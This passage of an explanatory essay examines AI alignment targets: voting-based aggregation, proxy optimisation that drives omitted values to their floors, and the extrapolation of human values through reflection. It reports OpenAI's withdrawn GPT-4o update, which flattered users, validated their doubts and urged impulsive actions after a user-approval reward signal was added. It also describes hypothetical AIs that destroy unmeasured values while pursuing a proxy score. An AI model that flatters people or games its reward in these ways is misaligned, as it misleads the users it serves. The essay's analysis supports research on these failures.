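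Others think the danger is small in practice. One reader of the post guessed that nobody would remain a fanatic of this kind after reflection, and noted that designers could exclude any who did, though excluding people makes a goal harder to agree on. The same reader suggested that artificial minds might be able to feel about as much happiness as suffering, which would put us in the first row of the table, where the fanatics' gain is modest. Cederborg replied that the parliament would still give the largest bonus to whoever was most determined to hurt others, whatever the population. He is right about the design, but the size of the bonus depends on unknown facts about extrapolated people and artificial minds.

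Cederborg thinks the fault is more general than the voting rule. In his example, an AI takes its preferences about an ordinary man called Steve from billions of people, and Steve has no meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. Cederborg's remedy is to ignore a preference about Steve unless it expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of counting it. Everyone gets the same protection, so the fanatics can no longer threaten the heretics with the worst punishment, and the heretics have no reason to vote for a lesser one.

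The rule is hard to apply in some cases. A burglar's victims want him in prison, and he is unlikely to approve of counting that preference. A fanatic may also sincerely believe that punishment saves Steve's soul, so the wish to punish him sounds like concern for his well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the terms would exclude the fanatics' wishes, but someone would have to write that reading into the system. He calls the influence the rule requires necessary but far from sufficient, and concedes that it will often be unclear whether a design provides it.

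Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the argument to every AI that does what a group wants. A commenter on that post agreed that people should analyse such goals before using them, but doubted that developers would choose any of them for the first AI with general human-level abilities, and expected them to build a system that follows instructions because that is easier. If the commenter is right, Cederborg's argument applies to a later decision, but it remains a strong objection to any scheme that adds up what people want for each other without asking them.

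### Competition to appear good

Even wishes that aren't hostile can become extreme. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries that competition for status drives moral views to extremes. For example, suppose everyone in a group of donors gives 5% of their income, and each year everyone wants to give one percentage point more than the previous year's average. If they all succeed, after ten years they will be giving 15%, though none of them set out to give that much. The result may be good for donations, but zeal in punishing people seen as insufficiently pure could rise in the same way.

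In *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai argues that people who care about status try both to do good and to appear to do good. These aims diverge when a project is risky, because admitting that it might do great harm often means admitting that it does less good than it seems to. People therefore have a motive to hide such risks from others, and perhaps from themselves. This could weaken one of the usual restraints on a moral campaign.

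An AI that learned from the words and actions of people competing to be virtuous might mistake the result of their rivalry for their considered values. Yudkowsky proposes asking what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. This could remove the rivalry if they regard it as petty, but it could also intensify it, since someone competing to be virtuous wishes above all to be more virtuous. Dai's worry is plausible but hard to measure, and people also gain status by being kind or moderate.

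### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

A language model that learns from its users' approval can similarly learn to seem helpful without being helpful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then withdrew it because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

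OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably added to the shift towards sycophancy.

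OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change could have a large effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores higher overall, with 9.2 against 8.7. If the weight on approval rises to 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, with 10.5 against 10. Training would then push the model towards flattery whenever it faced this choice, much as the town's whole budget moved from clinics to schools. Wang and colleagues add that features such as flattery are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning, so training tends to exaggerate them.

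The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But those users' ratings reflected the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded, so they were a poor check on that signal. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and user ratings.

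The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality can't suit every preference.

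This is OpenAI's own account, which it called an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company did not report an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. So there is good evidence that the finished model gave far too much weight to pleasing people, but weaker evidence about how much the new signal contributed. The signal also had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with the answer.

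## Indifference to something people value

Giving no weight to something people value becomes a problem when an AI controls a resource that the neglected thing needs. Otherwise, it is often harmless. A spelling checker, for example, gives no weight to rivers but does not harm them.

Suppose an AI divides water between a valley's farms and its river, where people fish and swim. Its designers told it to grow as much food as possible and forgot to mention the river. This AI is indifferent to the river. It takes the river's water only because the crops can always use a little more and its score doesn't count the river. If it instead treated the river as something bad, it would drain the river even in a year when nobody wanted the water.

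Say the people of the valley value a division at √x + √y, where x is the farms' water and y is the river's. The farms start with 10 units:

| Farms | River | AI's score | Value to the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The first 40 units the AI moves do some good. An inspector who came when the farms had 80 units would still find the valley better off than at the start, though the best point had long passed. The last unit adds 0.05 to the value of the crops and takes one point from the river. The AI moves it anyway, because in its objective no loss to the river can outweigh even a tiny gain in food.

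### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) determine when omitting something from a goal does harm. They describe the world with L numerical attributes. People's utility, U, and a cost function, C, both increase with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. In the valley, C is x + y − 100. Each attribute also has a minimum value, which is zero for the river.

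People can tell the AI about only J of the L attributes. The AI receives a proxy that rises with each of those J attributes and does not depend on the others, and it changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. The results hold whichever sequence of changes it makes.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If it settled with some water still in the river, taking a little of that water would free resources that the AI could use to grow more crops. The proxy would then rise, so it had not yet reached its maximum.

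An attribute at its floor is not always a disaster, and a further theorem gives conditions under which it is. The main condition is compactness. For any level of utility, the states that reach that level and that available resources allow, ignoring the floors, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility down to that level or below it, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. By the same theorem, without compactness this guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

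Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that together ensure compactness. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the cost of a little more of an attribute must never approach zero. An attribute's sensitivity (the utility of a little more of it divided by the cost of that increase) must also shrink towards zero as the attribute grows.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) gives an example in which the harm from ignoring something people value depends on how low it can fall. A world has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra point of either attribute takes twice the resources of the last. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness will reduce beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, happiness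 and total utility are both about 4.25. If it is −100, the AI gives up another 100 points of beauty to raise happiness by about 0.07, to 4.32, and total utility falls to about −95.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and a cap of 100 on the sum of their squares represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1. Setting all four to 5 would have given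 20. The same rise and fall occurs whichever two attributes the designers choose. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches a familiar complaint about such platforms.

### Neth's critique

Neth accepts that omitted attributes fall to their floors. He doubts that compactness explains why this is bad.

The theorem is limited because it only covers what would happen if a floor were low enough. In the happiness and beauty example with a floor of 0, a world that starts with 3 points of each falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts with 2 points of each rises from 4 to 4.25, so the crude proxy has improved it. Compactness holds in both cases.

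Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Every feasible state is then at least as good as that limit, and the feasible states extend downwards without end. Neth rescales the totals in his example to between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))). People still rank every state as before, and the AI still reduces beauty to its minimum, but compactness no longer holds. So compactness can't be what makes the proxy harmful.

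He suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and any possible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The valley meets this second condition because it starts at 12.6, and with a dry river no division can be worth more than 10.

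Actual Balance already includes much of the conclusion it is meant to prove. The AI will empty the river, and under this condition a valley with an empty river is worse than today's. But people can check the condition for one thing at a time by asking whether they would exchange the present world for the richest possible world without that thing. Most people would refuse if the thing were friendship, and might agree if it were garden gnomes. The condition also requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it applies even to people who doubt that value can be measured on a precise scale.

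Neth also points out that the model covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave some attributes out. A proxy can instead track everything people value, but more crudely. For example, someone who doesn't know how much two goods matter might add them up. The harm depends on what is crude about the proxy. If the dam's AI maximises 2√x + √y, which gives the farms twice their proper weight, it sends them 80 units and leaves the river 20, and the valley gets 13.4 instead of 14.1. If it maximises 1.01x + y, it sends all the water to the farms, just as the linear sum gave the town's whole budget to clinics. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which even proxies that depend on every attribute can be catastrophic.

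A proxy might also measure something that people don't care about but that usually accompanies something they do care about. Neth shows that the result about floors covers this case too, because its proof requires only that the proxy increase with whatever it measures.

The original conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. An AI that optimises hard enough will strip resources from whatever its proxy omits, and people will end up worse off than today if they can't do without the omitted thing. The claim that utility falls without limit needs much stronger assumptions. Both versions cover only the long run, not how soon the damage begins. Both also assume that cutting back on any attribute frees resources for the others. If the farm workers lived on fish, for example, the AI would have a reason to keep some water in the river, at least until machines replaced the workers.

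### Holding things constant and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to prevent the harm. One is to make the AI leave every omitted attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score is then a real gain. But the AI has to know which attributes to leave unchanged, and the designers omitted some of them because they couldn't list or measure them.

The other is to let people change the proxy as they go. In the worst case this does not help, because the AI could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI wastes nothing and reduces omitted attributes only to increase the ones it counts. People can then keep the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and update it as the world changes. In the valley, they would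 tell the AI to count crops until the farms had 50 units, and then stop it. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the AI holds all the others constant, the process reaches the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a looser rule under which people stop optimising when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving. Even that can be hard to judge, because damage may appear late or have some other cause, and people are probably not watching the attributes that the proxy omits.

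### A future without boredom

In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that omitting a single human value could make the future dull, pointless or empty, even if an AI got everything else right. For example, he imagines an AI that has every human value except boredom. It turns the stars into civilisations full of minds that have the most exciting experience ever discovered, over and over.

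Suppose an AI plans a million hours of a woman's life. It scores each hour for pleasure, friendship, beauty and everything else she values except variety. After 1,000 hours of trying things out, it finds an experience that scores 10 points and repeats it for the remaining 999,000 hours, for a score of 9.99 million. If the nth repetition is really worth only 10/n points to her, those hours are worth about 144 points in total. A varied life at 6 points an hour would have given her 6 million. The AI rejects that life because it scores 4 points an hour lower and the AI gives no weight to variety, so it would do the same however small the difference.

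A capable AI may have a reason to seek novelty even if it doesn't value it, because exploring is how it finds better options. But Yudkowsky argues that an AI that explores only for this reason will stop when further searching is no longer worth the effort. Another objection is that many people are happy to earn money and status in the same way year after year. He answers that these people still don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema.

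The size of the loss depends on how quickly repetition loses its value. If a repeat of the woman's best hour were never worth less than 5 points, the repetitive life would be worth about 5 million, not far below the varied one. Yudkowsky's claim that almost all value would disappear therefore holds only if boredom is so strong that no amount of anything else makes up for endless repetition. He says there is more than one human value whose loss would be enough to remove almost all value, but he doesn't say this about every human value.

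### When a concept drops out of the AI's model of the world

An AI can also become indifferent to something that its designers did include in its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents that replace their ontology, meaning their model of what the world contains. One such agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, its new model has no clearly defined atoms and may not mention them at all, so the agent can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a human example, in which a believer loses faith in God and has to rebuild her aims around a new view of the world.

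Splintering leaves a concept with several plausible extensions, but here the new model may contain nothing that obviously corresponds to the old concept. De Blanc says that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan. In practice, its behavior would depend on its program. It might halt with an error, which would at least alert its operators. But if the program awards points for each suitably moving atom and finds no atoms, it could give every option zero. The agent would then pursue any other goals it had, as if temperature had never been one of them.

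Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that this is the wrong response. It imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then discovers that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. Some members conclude that warmth was never real and stop caring about it. Others conclude that the moving particles are warmth, and still prefer warm summers to cold winters. Each attitude is internally consistent, and someone who has fully adopted one has no reason to switch to the other. An AI that had dropped a value in this way would therefore have no reason to restore it, however well it reasoned.

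Arbital proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that other thing in the same way. It argues to people who haven't yet made up their minds that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing. The rule matters because people have similar doubts about things they really do value. For example, they ask what the point of happiness is if it is just neurons firing.

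The rule is harder to apply when one concept turns out to cover two things. Suppose the same species had valued the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of chilli peppers as a single good. The fireplace's heat is a matter of temperature, while the pepper is only spicy. The species could go on to value temperature, spiciness, both or neither. An AI that knew physics might choose temperature because that is what scientists mean by heat. The preferences of people who loved hot food would then stop counting without anyone having decided that they should.

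The rule can also preserve too much. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which people thought heat was a fluid called caloric and came to believe that they valued the fluid itself. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they should have gone back to their original liking for warmth. It would have been silly to value the nearest real substitute, such as electricity, instead. But an AI that threw out every moral belief with a mistake in its history would discard some worth keeping. Arbital's example is the belief that all sapient beings should have rights, which isn't innate and spread partly through Christian ideas about souls.

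De Blanc tried to automate the translation. His method maps each state in the new model to a state, or a mixture of states, in the old one, and also maps the old states to the new ones. It adjusts the two maps until each model can predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. The agent then scores a new state by the value of the old states it corresponds to.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten attempts matched the ends to the ends, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The map split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones, and it would have changed other goals more. An agent that wanted the third position of four would give full value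 to the fourth position of five and about half value to the third.

Under this method a value can't vanish, because every new state corresponds to some mixture of old ones. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. It also doesn't involve asking anyone what they want. A woman who learns that "heat" was two things might realise that she had only cared about the fire, but De Blanc's map would divide the value according to which new states behave most like the old ones.

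## Telling a faulty reversal from a justified change of mind

People sometimes reverse their values for good reasons. Suppose a planter in 1800 thinks slavery is good for everyone, including the people he enslaves. He then reads accounts by people who escaped it, learns how they grieved for children sold away from them, and comes to see slavery as a crime. An AI that extended his earlier values under a strict ban on reversals would keep defending slavery on his behalf.

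If a person's target values include what he would endorse on reflection, the planter hasn't reversed his values by dropping an opinion that didn't survive reflection. But years of propaganda can also change what someone endorses, so an AI needs some way to tell which changes count as reflection.

Shock alone doesn't show that a reversal is faulty. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing their country in 2000, and asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have doubted that abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects that any good future would horrify people today in some similar way.

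### The argument for trusting reflection

The case for following a person's reflection wherever it leads has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each version of the person approves of the change that produces the next version.
2. If one version approves of a second, and the second approves of a third, then the first has good reason to approve of the third.
3. The first version therefore has good reason to approve of the last.

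In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) tells a story about successive versions of himself in which the first premise holds and the conclusion looks absurd. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly impartial between humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, so he extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 suspects there is art in everything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 is appalled that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining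 objects in an unchanging world.

Armstrong claims only that his values could drift this way, not that they would. He says he can trust the person he wants to be to act well, but he can't trust that person to want to become the right person in turn, especially several steps later.

He doubts the second premise, which fails if approval means tolerating small differences. If the seven versions sit at equal steps on a line from 0 to 6, and each approves of any values within one point of its own, then each approves of its neighbours, but Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 are six points apart and don't approve of each other. The premise is also unreliable if approval means being fairly sure that a change is an improvement. If each change has an independent 95% chance of being an improvement, the chance that all six are is about 74%, and for twenty changes it is about 36%.

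Armstrong rejects one possible defence of Armstrong 7's values, that they have a special claim on him because they lie at the end of a path he would choose. He says that now he knows where the path goes, he will choose a different one, even if that means being less altruistic or learning less. He also denies that values gain authority by having developed from his own, since he thinks torture could make him accept any values.

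The planter could make the same reply. If he were told that reading those accounts would make him an abolitionist, he could resolve never to read them. Armstrong would favor his initial values whenever the conflict is large, and a planter who followed that rule would go on supporting slavery.

### Which step went wrong

Yudkowsky responded to the story by imagining that he shows it to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule that forbids it. Other readers who tried to answer disagreed about which step it was. One picked the story's first step, because "more altruism" is too vague an aim to preserve anybody's values. Another picked the last, because the earlier steps at least have reasons behind them.

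The best objections concern the middle of the story. An unclear border between sentient and non-sentient things doesn't make everything equally sentient. Value also comes in degrees, so a man could value a rock slightly and a child enormously without any turmoil. Yudkowsky's proposal also makes people more intelligent as it extrapolates them, and one reader argued that a more intelligent Armstrong 5 would notice that deciding to value "all worthwhile things" is circular. Armstrong answered that the example was only illustrative and anyone who found a step implausible should substitute another kind of drift. That is fair, but it leaves open how often such drift could survive an intelligent person's scrutiny.

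Lukas Gloor, another reader, was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. Gloor would give Armstrong 1 no vote on the outcome until Armstrong 1 had gone through all the arguments. Gloor agrees that something has gone wrong in the story, but because of the reasoning at each step rather than the strangeness of the conclusion.

Armstrong suggested a test that counts the end points and ignores the content of the steps. If ten trillion different starting points led to only a thousand final sets of values, the outcome would depend more on the process than on the people, and he would call the process clearly flawed. A reader using the name gjm disagreed, arguing that most optimisation processes have only a few acceptable end points, even when they can begin from infinitely many places, and that the same may be true of moral reflection.

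The number of people who arrive at the same view proves little, because a faulty process can produce agreement as well as a sound one. A thousand people who take the same drug may all arrive at the same delusion, just as a thousand pupils who start with different wrong answers to a sum should all arrive at the right one. Varying the process would be more informative. The pupils will still agree if some use pencil and paper and others use an abacus, but people who take a different drug will probably have a different delusion.

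### Ideal advisers and Sobel's objections

Philosophers had worked on a version of this problem for more than a century. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. The idea needs adjusting, because a woman who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would already know the times and would not want to look them up. Later philosophers therefore asked what the informed version would advise the actual woman to want. Rosati (1995) named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

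Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to two intuitions, that a person's good is connected to what moves her and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. These intuitions conflict in Armstrong's story. Each version of Armstrong judges itself an improvement on the last, but nothing about Armstrong 7's plan moves Armstrong 1. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the first intuition as a requirement that the standards we use not be completely alien to the person's own ends.

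Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that compares these theories with Yudkowsky's proposal, sets out four of his objections. They are easiest to see with a woman who could become either a nun or a sailor:

- **Too many voices.** Her ideal self at thirty might recommend the convent and her ideal self at sixty the sea, and nothing obvious decides between them.
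- **Unreliable memories.** Sobel holds that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil the experience of another. The adviser would have to live as a nun, forget it, live as a sailor, and then recover both sets of memories. But remembering a convent after years at sea is very different from living in one.
- **Madness.** Living, forgetting and remembering so many lives might drive the adviser insane.
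- **Better off dead.** After a perfect existence, the adviser might look at the ordinary woman as we might look at our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general worry that the limitations these theories remove help shape how people value things. A woman who had lived every possible life might no longer care about anything the way the actual woman does.

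The essay answers the first three objections by proposing to simulate many versions of the woman, each with one life, and let them vote and bargain, so that no version has to forget anything. It acknowledges that none of them could compare her own life with all the others, and that if most possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection would give the mad versions a majority.

In his reply in the discussion, Yudkowsky disputes the amnesia model's assumption that the right judgement of a life is the one you would make after living it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that prediction to count as a reason to give him heroin. He wants possible futures to be judged by his current values, using accurate knowledge of what those futures would be like.

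Yudkowsky thinks the "better off dead" judgement comes from a known quirk of human psychology: people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their own position, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Suppose not existing is worth 0, the woman's ordinary life 60 and the adviser's life 100. An adviser who sees the ordinary life as a drop of 40 from her own, and counts losses 2.25 times, scores it at −90 and might judge it worse than not existing. Yudkowsky would convert such judgements into values for the outcomes themselves before asking for advice, which puts the ordinary life back at 60. Another reader thought the natural advice would be to raise the woman to the adviser's level. That would spare her life, but it would impose the change whose value is in question.

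*Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's paper, finds that his argument depends on requiring an adviser who never makes a mistake. No moral theory could meet that standard, since anyone following any theory can be deceived about the facts. The theories Sobel criticizes define what is good for a person and must give the right answer in every case, but an AI only needs a better estimate than the person's present opinions would give it.

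The same post reports an objection from David Enoch that is harder to answer. We make sure a watch has good batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a reading taken on a dying battery would be as correct as any other. Similarly, if people's attitudes determine what is valuable, it is unclear why the attitudes they would have after reflection should have more authority than their current ones.

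One possible answer is that people already want their opinions corrected. The planter may want his views on slavery to rest on the truth about the people he enslaves, in which case correcting his false beliefs serves a wish he already has. This answer gives reflection authority only as far as the person's present wishes extend. Yudkowsky's proposal also starts from the person as he is now, because an AI has to take its first idea of "wiser" from his current judgement. It can then work out what a slightly wiser version of him would mean by the word, and repeat the process while tracking how far it has moved from his original judgement.

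### Spread, muddle and distance as cautions

Yudkowsky would use that record of distance, along with spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction), to decide how much weight an extrapolated wish should carry. Distance also depends on how firm the steps leading to the wish were.

People's preferences can be muddled even about important choices. Suppose a man would wish he were single if he married, and wish he were married if he stayed single. We can't settle the matter by asking which he prefers. As *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out, we would then have to decide which preference should break the tie.

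In Yudkowsky's scheme, all three measures weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. An AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way.

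These cautions would probably stop Armstrong 7. His values have a large spread, because Armstrong says the drift could equally have made him completely indifferent, or concerned only with reducing suffering. His plan is also drastic. Yudkowsky's rule requires more agreement the more narrowly an action steers the future, and a world without life or change is a very narrow target, even if Armstrong 7 might describe the plan as merely stopping animals from eating one another.

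Distance works less well as a measure, because Yudkowsky assumes in grading it that anyone who comes to understand an extrapolated wish will agree with it. Armstrong 1 understands Armstrong 7 perfectly and still rejects him, so none of the grades fits this case. Only the clause about firm steps counts against the plan, and somebody has to judge how firm each step is.

The planter's later horror at slavery is a "don't do that", so the scheme favors it. But Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to avoid a narrow set of futures than a broad one. Slavery was widespread in 1800, and ending it ruled out much of what people then expected the future to contain, so prohibiting it would require more agreement. A rule that makes broad prohibitions hard to pass will therefore protect the worst practices when they are most common.

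Yudkowsky calls the three measures ad hoc. Later in the same essay, he leaves the rules about influence out of the initial design and treats them as something humanity might adopt for itself, because building them in from the start could make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design.

### Causes of the change

The three measures mostly describe the extrapolated wish. Other tests concern what produced it, and the first is whether the person learned new facts. The planter had believed that the people he enslaved were content, and he learned that they weren't. Armstrong's successors learn almost nothing, and most of their changes come from worrying about definitions. Viruses blur the border of life, for example, but that doesn't settle whether to value them.

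This test separates the two cases well, but it would reject some good changes. A planter who knew exactly how enslaved people suffered, and didn't care, would need something other than information to change his mind. He might change it by applying to their children the standard he already applied to his own. New information can also mislead when somebody selects it, even if all of it is true. A reader of Armstrong's story pointed out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about other people, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make him care less.

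The AI could guard against selection by running the planter's extrapolation a hundred times, varying the order of the accounts or the people he discusses them with, and acting only on conclusions he reaches in nearly every run. If he rejects slavery in 97 runs, the order of his reading probably didn't decide the matter. If some of Armstrong's runs end in the destruction of life, others in indifference and others in a concern for animals, the AI shouldn't act on any of those results. One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal suggested interpreting "coherent" this way. The reader was almost certain that he would want an end to involuntary human death under any reasonable extrapolation, and less certain about the deaths of other animals.

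Agreement between paths doesn't reveal an error that all the paths share. Suppose the simulated world in which the planter reflects was built by people who believe that the enslaved feel little pain. He could live there for centuries, meet thousands of them, and find the belief confirmed every time. The AI's model of him could also be inadequate. If it was trained only on his business letters, it might include his skill at selling cotton but no capacity to be moved by another person's grief. Giving that model more knowledge would make it a better trader, and all hundred runs would agree that slavery should continue. The builders have to decide what to include in the simulated world and the model before they have any of the wisdom they hope to gain from them.

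### Consent, manipulation and speed

A more demanding test requires the original person to accept the new values after hearing the reasons for them. One reader of Armstrong's story suggested simulating an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7, with both sides' factual mistakes corrected. Armstrong 1 would presumably remain unconvinced, so the AI would ignore Armstrong 7. The planter might be persuaded, but a more committed racist might not be. The reader was willing to accept that such a man's extrapolated values would stay racist.

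Another reader considered a stricter version, in which the AI makes no change unless the present person would accept everything that follows from it. He saw that this rule would stop racists from ever improving, and suggested a limit of two or three steps instead. Three steps would turn Armstrong 1 into Armstrong 4, who cares equally about all sentient creatures. Many people would find that odd, but it is far less extreme than destroying all life. Steps are hard to count, however, because one long conversation might be a single step or fifty.

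People can also refuse changes they would later be glad of. In one reader's analogy, children learn that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and they try to solve "the problem of growing up". The analogy supports the case for reflection only if the adults are right to care more about work, and another reader suggested that adults mostly work so they can afford to play.

A test for manipulation has to distinguish persuasion by argument from other ways of changing someone's mind. LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition as a moral theory gives the example of rotating spiral patterns that hack the brain of anyone who looks at them. To exclude such influences, it would count only the kinds of argument that people themselves would endorse as valid. It also considers a pill that makes you want to kill people. On this theory, the pill doesn't make killing right for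 you, because "right" refers to what your actual mind would conclude, and the pill only changes what you want.

This rule excludes the torture that Armstrong mentions, but it doesn't separate his story from the planter's, since nobody manipulates either man. The rule also has to use the original person's standards. As one reader observed, the society of Armstrong 7 might regard hypnosis as a perfectly ethical way to talk to lesser minds, and avoiding it as a waste of resources.

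Treating gradual change as safer than sudden change gives the wrong answer in both cases. Armstrong reaches his terrible conclusion by small steps, while the planter might change his mind in one night after reading a single account. Slow change does give other people time to object, which is useful if they have the power to stop it.

Gloor's advice to check the reasoning at each step works better. One way to do this is to apply the same reasoning to a subject where everyone knows the answer. Armstrong 4 infers from an unclear border that there is no important difference between the two sides, but the same reasoning would show that no man is bald. The planter reasons that if he condemns selling his own children, he should condemn selling other people's, and similar reasoning works well wherever the cases are alike in the ways that matter. An AI could combine this check with those based on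 new information and many paths, and require stronger support from all of them before acting on a conclusion that the original person rejected.

The hardest step to classify is Armstrong 3's decision that animals should count equally. He learns no new facts in the story, but a real person might reach the same view by learning about animals' minds. Armstrong 3's comparison with his own suffering also has the same form as the planter's. Some people who heard the whole argument would agree, and others would still refuse. LessWrong's article says that if a trustworthy AI told you that you would stop wanting to eat cows after thinking about it, you would have learned something about whether eating them is right. Armstrong might accept the prediction and still ask why his later self should be the judge.

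## How accurate a proxy must be to exclude catastrophe

Even if people agreed on which later self should be the judge, an AI would have only an approximation of that self's values, and somebody would have to decide how close the approximation needs to be. Yudkowsky thinks it must be very close. He claims in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail.

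Boredom is only one of his examples. An AI that gave no weight to contact with reality might put everyone in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. One that gave no weight to consciousness might fill galaxies with flourishing that nobody experiences. More generally, he claims that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

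The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these examples in *An even deeper atheism* and cites Katja Grace's objection that they are very particular kinds of small change. Deleting consciousness might take one line of code, but few people would call it a small mistake about what they want. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on how we measure the size of an error.

### A test that a catastrophic proxy can pass

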